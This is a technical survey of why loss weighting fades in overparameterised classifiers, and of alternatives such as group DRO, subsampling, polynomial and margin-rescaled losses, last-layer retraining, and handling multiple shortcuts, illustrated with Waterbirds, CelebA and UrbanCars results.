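Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, measured how much loss weights change a real network. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 collection. The weights favoured either class by up to 256 to 1. They trained each network for 1,000 passes through the data and repeated every setting from nine random starting points. They counted how many test images each network classified as dogs.

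Early in training, networks that put more weight on dogs classified more images as dogs. The differences then shrank, and after 1,000 passes the weights had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random start. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine starts before comparing weights, which tends to raise the first figure. Even so, the results suggest that the weights had little effect by the end of training.

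The effect of the weights faded slowly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, a task that normally takes three or four passes through the data, the predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. This may explain why weighting appeared to work in some earlier studies. A 2018 study that used weights on CIFAR-10 trained for 10 passes, while Byrd and Lipton found that test accuracy could take 200 to settle.

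They also tried several changes to the training procedure:

- A penalty on large parameters restored part of the weights' effect.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training and often serves the same purpose as a penalty, did not.
- A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 passes. Without batch normalisation it behaved like the plain network.
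- Removing images of one class changed the predictions clearly, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about using the penalty as a remedy. It makes the effect of a weight depend on the penalty's strength, and no theory of propensities specifies what that strength should be.

### Why the weights drop out

The argument about zero loss needs refining for classifiers, because their usual loss, the logistic loss, never reaches zero. It equals log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where the margin *m* is the amount by which the model's score favours the correct label, and it keeps falling as *m* grows. Once every margin is positive, training can always lower the loss by scaling up the parameters. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects which label the model predicts.

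Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate, this direction approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. The gap depends on where the examples lie, not on how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues explain that giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't change the widest gap.

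A toy problem makes the fading visible. Put one common example at *x* = −1 and one rare example at *x* = 1, and let the classifier predict the rare class when θ*x* + *b* is positive. For large margins the logistic loss is almost e^(−*m*), so with a weight *w* on the rare example the total loss is

$$w\, e^{-(\theta + b)} + e^{-(\theta - b)}.$$

For a given slope θ, the best intercept is *b* = ½ log *w*, which puts the boundary at *x* = −log *w* / (2θ). With the Waterbirds ratio of 62, the boundary lies at −0.41 when θ is 5, at −0.04 when θ is 50 and at −0.004 when θ is 500. The weight adds a fixed amount to the rare example's margin, and that amount becomes negligible as the margins grow.

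Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how fast this happens. For separable data and a linear classifier, after *t* steps of gradient descent the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log n + D_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here γ\* is the maximum margin and *M* limits how uneven the weights may be. The vector *p*\* describes how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin boundary, and *D_KL* measures how far the weights are from *p*\*. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training converges but not which boundary it converges to. Convergence is faster when the weights are concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary.

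The log *t* in the denominator makes convergence extremely slow. Going from a million steps to a billion lowers the bound by only a third. A weighted classifier can therefore fit every training example while it is still far from the limit and the loss weights still have some influence.

Xu and colleagues also considered data that no straight boundary can separate. Any straight boundary then misclassifies some examples. The part of the solution that handles these examples stays finite, and the weights determine the value it converges to.

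### Zhai and colleagues' theorems

These results concern weights that stay fixed. Zhai and colleagues extended them to generalised reweighting, in which the weights may change at every step, as they do in Group DRO. Their Theorem 1 is about a linear model with squared loss, whose training step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{(t)} \left(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\right) x_i,$$

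where η is the learning rate and $v_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example *i* at step *t*. The theorem assumes that the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. This requires at least as many parameters as examples. The proof has three steps:

1. Every update is a combination of the training inputs. The total change from the starting point therefore stays in their span, the set of all such combinations. The weights alter the coefficients but can't take the parameters out of the span.
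2. Only one set of parameters within reach fits all the examples. If there were two, their difference *u* would satisfy *u·x_i* = 0 for every input. But *u* is itself a combination of the inputs, so *u·u* = 0 and the two are the same.
3. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must converge to that one solution.

The final model depends on the inputs, the labels and the starting point, but not on the weights. A second theorem guarantees that the training loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each weight converges to a positive value. Zhai and colleagues illustrated the weights' lack of effect on the final model with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, equal-groups weighting and Group DRO all produced the same 784 parameters.

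The extension to neural networks relies on an approximation. In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little during training that the output is almost linear in the change:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta^{(0)}) + \left(\theta - \theta^{(0)}\right) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta^{(0)}).$$

The gradients at the starting point then replace the inputs, and the same span argument applies. The hard part was proving that the approximation holds throughout training as the example weights change. Zhai and colleagues found a flaw in an earlier proof for ordinary training and repaired it by starting the last layer's connection weights at zero. With squared loss, the gap between the reweighted network's predictions and those of ERM shrinks to zero as the width grows.

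With the logistic loss, linear models provably converge to the maximum-margin classifier under any such method. The proof does not extend to unpenalised networks, because their parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down.

Adding a penalty makes the loss weights matter only if it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training data closely. If a penalised wide network trained with squared loss still gets its average training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by an amount of order √ε.

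These theorems apply only under certain assumptions. The linear approximation rules out learning new features during training, which ordinary networks do, and practitioners often stop training long before convergence. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both points but add that on several realistic benchmarks, reweighting has not clearly beaten ERM even with early stopping. The theorems also require positive weights, so they don't cover subsampling, which gives discarded examples a weight of zero.

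### Giving up the perfect fit

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways of preventing a perfect fit. They either raised the penalty on large parameters from its usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or stopped training after a few passes. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Training | ERM, test images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
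| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, Group DRO had no better worst-group accuracy than ERM when both fitted the training set perfectly, but more than twice ERM's accuracy when a regularization penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit. A network that can't fit every example must make some errors, and the weights influence which groups those errors fall on. Under ERM they fall mostly on the rare groups, so the penalty and early stopping lowered its worst-group accuracy.

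The Waterbirds results fit the theory less well. Under standard training, both methods classified every training image correctly, yet Group DRO was 17 points better on the worst group. This may be because convergence is slow, or because standard training already included batch normalisation and a weak penalty. A perfect training score therefore does not prove that the weights have stopped mattering.

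The type of regularization also matters. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty gave results similar to or worse than those with no penalty, while early stopping raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group of Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss before Group DRO compares the groups, where *C* is a tuned constant. This term is 7.9 times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

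Idrissi and colleagues later got much better results with tuned ERM, which suggests that the very low ERM figures in the table partly reflect settings that suited Group DRO.

### Why discarding data can work where weighting fails

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of the model and trained every model with equal-groups weights. On CelebA, they used a small residual network and multiplied its width by up to 96. The narrowest version misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training examples and 25.6% of its test examples. The widest versions made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group's test examples, although their average error was lower.

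Results on Waterbirds followed the same pattern. The models were logistic regressions on up to 10,000 random projections of image features from a fixed network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with only 90 projections. Among models that fitted the training set perfectly, the lowest was 42.4%.

Their explanation is that large models tend to learn solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible. Of the two imaginary Waterbirds classifiers from the start, the one that relies on the background must memorise the 240 training images whose background doesn't match the bird. The one that judges the bird itself, with a 6% error rate, must memorise its roughly 288 mistakes. Relying on the background therefore requires less memorising, and weighting the loss changes neither count.

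Subsampling changes how many images a network must memorise. In a balanced subset of 224 images, half the birds appear on the background typical of the other class. A network that relies on the background must therefore memorise 112 images, compared with about 13 if it relies on the bird.

Sagawa and colleagues made this precise in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, the model can fit any single example by a combination that barely affects the others. The maximum-margin classifier is the one that separates the data with the smallest parameters, and memorising makes the parameters larger. If *n*_min is the number of examples that break the correlation, some classifier that uses the spurious feature and memorises the exceptions satisfies

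$$\|\theta_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le c_1 + \frac{c_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{while} \qquad \|\theta_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{c_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

for every classifier that uses only the core feature. The *c*'s are constants and σ² is the size of the noise. The core feature is noisy, so relying on it means memorising a fixed fraction of all *n* examples. When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut has the smaller parameters and wins.

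Their theorem shows that the worst-group error can then be at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. Without the noise features, the weighted model's worst-group error is below one quarter. The theorem needs an extreme imbalance, with at most one exception in 2,001 examples, but simulations with one exception in ten showed a similar effect. Larger models stopped doing worse when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise, or when they made the groups equal in size.

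Subsampling worked as the explanation predicts. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted model trained on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

This advantage appears mainly in models trained until they fit every training example. With careful tuning, Idrissi and colleagues found little difference between subsampling and equal group sampling. Subsampling is safer when nobody can tune the stopping time, but it discards most of the data when the smallest group is tiny.

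### Losses that preserve the effect of weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail of the logistic loss is to blame for the fading, and replace it with a polynomial one. For margins above a threshold β, their loss is

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{\left(m - (\beta - 1)\right)^{\alpha}},$$

and below the threshold it can be any convex, decreasing curve that joins smoothly. With α = 1 and β = 1, the toy problem's loss becomes *w*/(θ + *b*) + 1/(θ − *b*). The best intercept now makes the rare example's margin √*w* times the common one's. For a weight of 62, that is 7.9 times, which puts the boundary at −0.77 whatever the slope. Under this loss a weight multiplies the margin instead of adding to it, so growing parameters don't wash it out.

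For linear classifiers on separable data, they prove that gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{(y_i\, \theta \cdot x_i)^{\alpha}}$$

among directions that classify every example correctly. The weights are still in the formula at the end of training.

When a network fits every training example, the best weights are no longer the inverse propensities. Wang and colleagues analysed a problem with two classes in very high dimensions, where one class has τ times as many examples as the other. The rare class needed a weight of about τ³ instead of τ, because a weight of *w* changes the balance between the two classes' total gradients only by a factor of *w*^(1/3). In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth when the imbalance is severe.

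In networks that kept training after they fit every training example, the weighted polynomial loss beat the weighted logistic-type loss on two datasets, by as much as 9 points of test accuracy. One dataset had ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other was a 2% sample of CelebA with 33 blond men. Raising the weights to a power greater than one increased the polynomial loss's lead. Stopping early improved results with both losses, and on CelebA the difference between them was then no longer statistically significant.

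On CelebA the weights were squared, which gives the 33 blond men about 89% of the total weight, rather than the 25% they would have if all groups had equal weight. The training loss therefore no longer estimates the risk on the balanced test set, even though minimising it gave a better classifier for that set.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail and change the scores inside it. Their loss has three adjustable numbers for each class or group:

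$$\ell(m) = \omega \log\left(1 + e^{\iota}\, e^{-\Delta m}\right).$$

The weight ω multiplies the loss, ι shifts the margin as logit adjustment does, and Δ rescales it. For large margins the loss is close to ω e^ι e^(−Δ*m*), so a shift has the same effect as a weight, and that effect fades in the same way. Kini and colleagues prove that only Δ affects the limit for linear classifiers on separable data. If the rare class has half the Δ of the common class, its margin must be twice as large to reach the same loss, no matter how long training continues.

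At the start of training, a small Δ slows the learning of the rare class as a small weight would, because the gradient from an example is proportional to ωΔ when all scores are zero. Kini and colleagues therefore add the shift, which increases the rare class's gradients early on and becomes irrelevant later.

They trained networks on Waterbirds for 300 passes and measured worst-group accuracy at the end, averaging over ten runs.

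| Adjustment to the loss | Without Group DRO | With Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Shift only | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Rescaling only | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

Rescaling helped and the shift alone did little, consistent with the theorem. The standard deviations were mostly around 2 points, so the differences between the last two rows are too small to be meaningful. Kini and colleagues did not tune the adjustments here, but all these results are below the 84.6% and 86.0% that Group DRO reached in 2019 with a strong penalty or early stopping.

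Like inverse propensity weighting, Wang and colleagues' proposal minimises a weighted loss, but it changes the loss's tail and the weights. The other proposal rescales the margin, which changes the shape of each example's loss in a way that no fixed weight can.

### Why weights help early in training

Early stopping works only if the weights do something useful before their effect fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, study this early effect in a model small enough to solve exactly. They replace the network's internal features for each training example with a vector that training can set freely. These vectors are the columns of a matrix *H*, and multiplying by the last layer *W* gives the scores *WH*. Training fits the scores to a matrix *Z* of centred labels under squared loss.

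There are four classes, two common and two rare, and each common class has *R* times as many examples as each rare one. A singular value decomposition splits *Z* into independent patterns, each with a singular value σ that measures its size. There are three patterns here, and each corresponds to a distinction that the model must learn. Starting from very small parameters, the fraction of pattern *i* that the model has learned by time *t* is

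$$\frac{e^{2 \sigma_i \lambda_i t}}{e^{2 \sigma_i \lambda_i t} + \sigma_i / s^2 - 1},$$

where *s* is the size of the initial parameters and λ_*i* is the effective weight of the pattern, equal to 1 without weighting. As *t* grows, the fraction approaches 1 for any positive λ_*i*, which is why the weights make no difference at the end. But the time needed to learn the pattern is proportional to 1/(σ_*i* λ_*i*), so a weight can make up for a small singular value.

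Zhao and Thrampoulidis use weights proportional to the inverse square root of each class's frequency. For *R* = 10, their formulas give these relative learning times:

| Distinction | Singular value | Effective weight | Time without weights | Time with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common class from the other | 3.16 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common classes from rare ones | 2.35 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
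| One rare class from the other | 1.00 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the model in this case takes about three times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones, and this ratio grows with the square root of the imbalance. With weights, it learns both at the same time, and in general the slowest distinction takes at most about 41% longer than the fastest.

The same order appeared in a real network, a three-layer convolutional network trained on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of the other two. Without loss weighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare by step 150, but it distinguished the two rare digits only at step 183. With loss weighting, it had improved on all four by step 70, and its accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier.

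The network experiment used full inverse-frequency weights, whereas the theorem uses their square roots. Full weights would overcorrect in the small model, which would learn the rare distinction about three times earlier than the common one. This supports using square-root weights when training will stop early, but only as a way to balance learning speeds. The square-root-weighted loss is not an unbiased estimate of any stated risk.

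The model also describes rare classes rather than rare groups. It has no image features, so it can't represent a background that is easier to learn than a bird. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave the behaviour on new data to future work. For a spurious correlation, a practitioner still has to choose when to stop training by checking worst-group accuracy on validation images with attribute labels.

### Retraining only the last layer

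Kirichenko and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training the whole network with ERM, then freezing everything except the last layer and retraining that layer on group-balanced data. Their grey-background tests had suggested that ERM networks recognise the birds well but give the background too much influence on the final prediction, in which case only the last layer needs correcting.

Weights can matter again in this final step because the last layer is a linear classifier with far fewer parameters than the whole network. ResNet-50, the usual network for these benchmarks, passes 2,048 features to its last layer. AFR retrains that layer on 20% of the training set, or about 32,600 portraits on CelebA. A linear classifier generally can't fit that many unseen portraits perfectly, and Xu and colleagues showed that the weights determine part of the solution when the classifier can't separate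 the data.

These images should be new to the network. Its features were good enough to classify almost every original training image correctly, so the last layer could fit those again under any weights.

The problem returns when the retraining set is small. On Waterbirds, 20% of the training set is only 959 images, fewer than the 2,048 features, so the last layer can probably fit them all. Zhai and colleagues' theorems for linear models then apply to it without any approximation about wide networks. In that case, retraining on a balanced subset still helps because it changes the examples, but retraining with weights needs a penalty or early stopping.

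Holstege and colleagues' gains from learned group weights support the view that weights matter in the last layer, since they retrained only that layer.

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), LaBonte and co-authors found that last-layer retraining can greatly improve worst-group accuracy even when the retraining set contains only a small proportion of the worst group, so balanced data is less essential than it first seemed. Retraining the last layer on a held-out part of the training data did better than ERM on all of it.

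In more recent comparisons, the method performed similarly to Group DRO but not clearly better. The two performed almost equally on average in Qiao and colleagues' 2025 results, and Group DRO usually did better in the 2026 reproducibility study of shortcut corrections.

Retraining also can't supply a feature the network never learned, or cleanly remove one it has mixed with others. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

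## Shifts inside groups and attributes that were never recorded

Suppose a practitioner gets the weighting exactly right: the target shares match deployment, every group has plenty of images, and the network responds to the weights. The weighted loss can still give the wrong answer, because it measures each group's risk on training images. The true target risk minus the expected weighted loss is

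$$\sum_g q(g)\, R_g^{\text{dep}}(\theta) - \sum_g q(g)\, R_g^{\text{train}}(\theta) = \sum_g q(g)\left[R_g^{\text{dep}}(\theta) - R_g^{\text{train}}(\theta)\right],$$

where the superscripts mark a group's risk in deployment and in training. This leftover error is zero under group-conditional stability. The training shares do not appear in it, so counting them more carefully does not help.

In the earlier example, the error on waterbirds on land rose from 40% in training to 60% in deployment, and the leftover was 5 points with equal groups. It would be only 0.2 points if the target had the same group shares as the training set. Balancing therefore makes the estimate depend more on the group with the fewest images, whose images are also the least likely to be representative. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* suggests that this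 limits how well group DRO can generalise. More images of the same kind would correct an unlucky sample, but not a real change between training and deployment.

### Why other group weights do not cancel the error

For a single known model, different weights can close the remaining gap between estimated and true error. Raising the weight of waterbirds on land by half brings the example classifier's estimated error to 21.5%, which is its true error. But choosing this weight requires knowing the deployment error in advance, and the same correction fails for other models.

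A steadier classifier than the one in the example gets 45% of waterbirds on land wrong in both training and deployment. The two classifiers have the same error rates on the other three groups, and those rates do not change between training and deployment.

| Classifier | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, deployment | Balanced error, estimated | Balanced error, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
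| Example | 40% | 60% | 16.5% | 21.5% |
| Steadier | 45% | 45% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

The steadier classifier is better in deployment, but on training images the example classifier is at least as good in every group. The steadier one therefore cannot rank ahead under any non-negative group weights.

### Preparing for changes inside a group

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when a minority group changes. They altered one group in each of three datasets:

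- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test set.
- In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test set.
- In CMNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits, the minority digits were upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in the test set.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for two of the datasets. LISA trains on blends of images, DFR retrains the last layer, as proposed by Kirichenko and colleagues, and PDE starts with a small balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data.

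| Method | CMNIST, original | CMNIST, shifted | CelebA, original | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 65.9% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 42.9% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR | 59.8% | 28.0% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 72.6% | 65.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Hierarchical method | 73.6% | 71.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE was the best method on the original CelebA but lost 34.7 points under the shift, though its shifted result had a standard deviation of 11.2 points over three runs. The other existing methods lost about 29 to 30 points. On CMNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong by design, so even a perfect classifier would score about 75%.

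The shift reduced performance much less on Waterbirds. Group DRO fell from 94.1% to 91.7%, and the hierarchical method from 95.1% to 93.7%. These comparisons use corrected labels, because the original dataset lists three landbird species as waterbirds. Without the correction, the shift would seem to improve group DRO, from 90.6% to 91.7%.

Seabirds still appeared on water in training, so the networks had probably learned what they look like. The CelebA change was harder because every man with glasses in the training set had non-blond hair, which created a new shortcut. When Jo and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture influenced group DRO's mistakes, they found the face or the glasses instead of the hair.

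Weighting the training images cannot repair these shifts, since no weight can produce a seabird on land if the training set contains none. Jo and colleagues therefore also alter the images' features. They start from group DRO's ambiguity set, the set of distributions that training prepares for, which contains every mix of the training groups. Their hierarchical version also lets the distribution within each group change. It minimises

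$$\min_\theta \max_\lambda \sum_g \lambda_g\, \mathbb{E}_g\left[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell\big(f_\theta(z'), y\big)\right], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where *z(x)* stands for the features that the network passes to its last layer *f_θ*, and the λ's are group weights as in group DRO. The radius ε_g limits how far the features of an image can move, and it is larger for smaller groups.

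The training algorithm is the same as group DRO's, except that before computing the loss on an image, it moves the image's features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss. If this moves them further than ε_g, it brings them back to that distance.

For a small radius, the inner maximum is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε_g times the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the features. The added term penalises sensitivity to small changes in the features, especially in small groups. The objective bounds each group's risk under every shift within the radius, so it covers the remaining error only if the actual shift is within that radius.

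Nobody knows the right radius ε without deployment data. Jo and colleagues sort each group's training images along a line by their features and hold out the fifth at each end in turn. They choose the ε that gives the best minority-group accuracy on these held-out images. On Waterbirds, the two ends differed in beak length. In a group of 56 images, each end would contain only about 11. The method also assumes that future changes will resemble variation already in the data.

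The extra protection lowers average accuracy on the shifted CelebA, to 91.3% compared with 92.4% for group DRO, but not on the original. The method also needs group labels, and its worst-group accuracy still fell by 18.3 points under the CelebA shift.

### When balancing one attribute strengthens another

Glasses were a second attribute missing from the group labels. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found another in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. ImageNet has no labels for watermarks, but a standard network had learned to associate them with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered the network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

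Balancing a recorded attribute can strengthen a shortcut like this. Suppose a bird dataset has 1,000 images of each bird type, 95% of them on the matching background. About 10% of images carry a watermark, except that 80% of waterbirds on land do, because most of those came from one photo agency. Equal-groups weights make each group count as 500 images:

| Group | Images | With watermark | Weighted images | Weighted images with watermark |
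|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 950 | 95 | 500 | 50 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 5 | 500 | 50 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 40 | 500 | 400 |
| Waterbirds on water | 950 | 95 | 500 | 50 |

Before weighting, 13.5% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds have a watermark, so a classifier that looks only for watermarks is right 51.8% of the time. After weighting, the figures are 45% and 10%, and the same classifier is right 67.5% of the time. The weights have removed the link between bird and background but made the watermark much more useful for predicting the bird.

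If only 10% of waterbirds on land have a watermark in deployment, this classifier's error on that group is 90%, compared with 20% in training. The leftover error is a quarter of that 70-point difference, or 17.5 points. An unrecorded attribute therefore causes the same problem as any other change inside a group.

### UrbanCars and the whac-a-mole effect

Li and colleagues studied two shortcuts together in UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of training images, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two cues are independent within each type of car.

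They balanced the data by subsampling, using labels for one cue or both. The last three columns give accuracy when the named cue does not match the car.

| Labels used for balancing | Accuracy on data like the training data | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
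| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing the backgrounds solved the background problem but made the object problem much worse, and balancing the objects did the reverse. Li and colleagues think the model relied more on whichever cue was not balanced.

Another explanation, from *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), is that the two cues had been cancelling each other out. Suppose the shape of an urban car gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "urban", and the background and the nearby object each give odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the type of car they usually accompany. If the car is on a city street next to a cow, the two cues cancel, and the odds remain 9 to 1 in favour of the right answer. If balancing removes the background's influence but leaves the cow's unchanged, the cow outweighs the car's shape, and the odds become about 2 to 1 against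 the right answer.

The same change helps an urban car with both cues mismatched, cutting the odds against the right answer from 40:1 to about 2:1. In a simplified linear model with independent cues, Alavi proves that removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can harm other groups. The UrbanCars results fit this, since the lowest accuracy in each row is higher with balancing. The proof does not cover the watermark example, because the watermark there depends on the background.

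Alavi removes shortcuts by editing images instead of weighting them. In a version of Waterbirds with watermarks, randomising the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds with only a mismatched watermark. Randomising the watermarks as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Pseudo-groups do not avoid the problem, because the first model's errors may reveal only one shortcut at a time. On UrbanCars, ERM relied mostly on the background after one pass through the data, but about equally on the background and the object after two. JTT reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object when it used errors from the first pass, and did the reverse when it used errors from the second.

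### Why finer groups run out of examples

If both attributes are recorded, a practitioner can balance the groups formed by every combination of label and attributes. With a two-valued label and *k* two-valued attributes, there are 2^(*k*+1) groups, so each extra attribute halves the average group size. The rarest groups shrink much faster. In UrbanCars, 5% of the images of each car type have a mismatched background, but only 0.25% have both cues mismatched.

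Subsampling on the background alone keeps 10% of the images, while subsampling on both cues keeps only 1%, which is probably why accuracy on ordinary images fell to 71.1%. Weighting keeps every image, but the effective sample size still falls from 19% of the dataset when weighting on the background alone to 3.6% when weighting on both cues.

With more shortcuts, some groups become practically empty. Alavi trained networks on 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. The expected number of training images in which all four shortcuts mismatch the label is 0.05. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4%, and last-layer retraining reached 43.6%. Training on images edited to randomise all four shortcuts reached 70.9%, because editing can create the missing combinations.

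Alavi's method requires accurate edits. On ordinary Waterbirds, it reached 94.0% with exact background swaps but only 80.0% with AI-generated edits, well below the 92.2% from last-layer retraining with group labels.

### How much imperfect groups can help

Groups can be useful without matching the shortcut exactly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with a strong penalty on large parameters, but without giving group DRO the gender labels. They instead defined 64 groups using hair colour, an attribute related to gender (wearing lipstick), and four distractors (glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face).

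With the imperfect groups, worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the true groups and 37.8% for ERM. The imperfect groups therefore gave 84% of the true groups' improvement over ERM. This is encouraging, but the experiment did not test fixed weights, which could be very large for the smallest of the 64 groups.

Groups that don't capture the shortcut are much less useful, even if the model's performance differs between them. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not fix the gap. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women. When the test data were balanced for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

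Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. A shortcut matched the label in 95% of training examples from one population and 80% of those from the other. The table gives accuracy on the population where the model did worse, averaged across the datasets and across both group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used in training | Lowest accuracy across the two populations |
|---|---|
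| None (ERM) | 70.5% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
| Population and label | 69.9% |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% |
| Shortcut and label, with errors in 50% of group labels | 74.1% |
| Shortcut, population and label | 79.2% |

Grouping by the shortcut helped the worse-off population, even when many group labels were wrong, while grouping by population did not. Adding population to the shortcut groups helped slightly more, but these datasets had enough examples of every combination.

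A practitioner who doesn't know the shortcut can therefore try recorded attributes that might be related to it, as lipstick is to gender. Tan and colleagues point out that if an attribute is unrecorded and has no proxy in the data, a change in its relation to the label cannot be identified. Ordinary benchmarks may also miss the problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that they mainly check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, and a model that passes may still rely on an unknown one.
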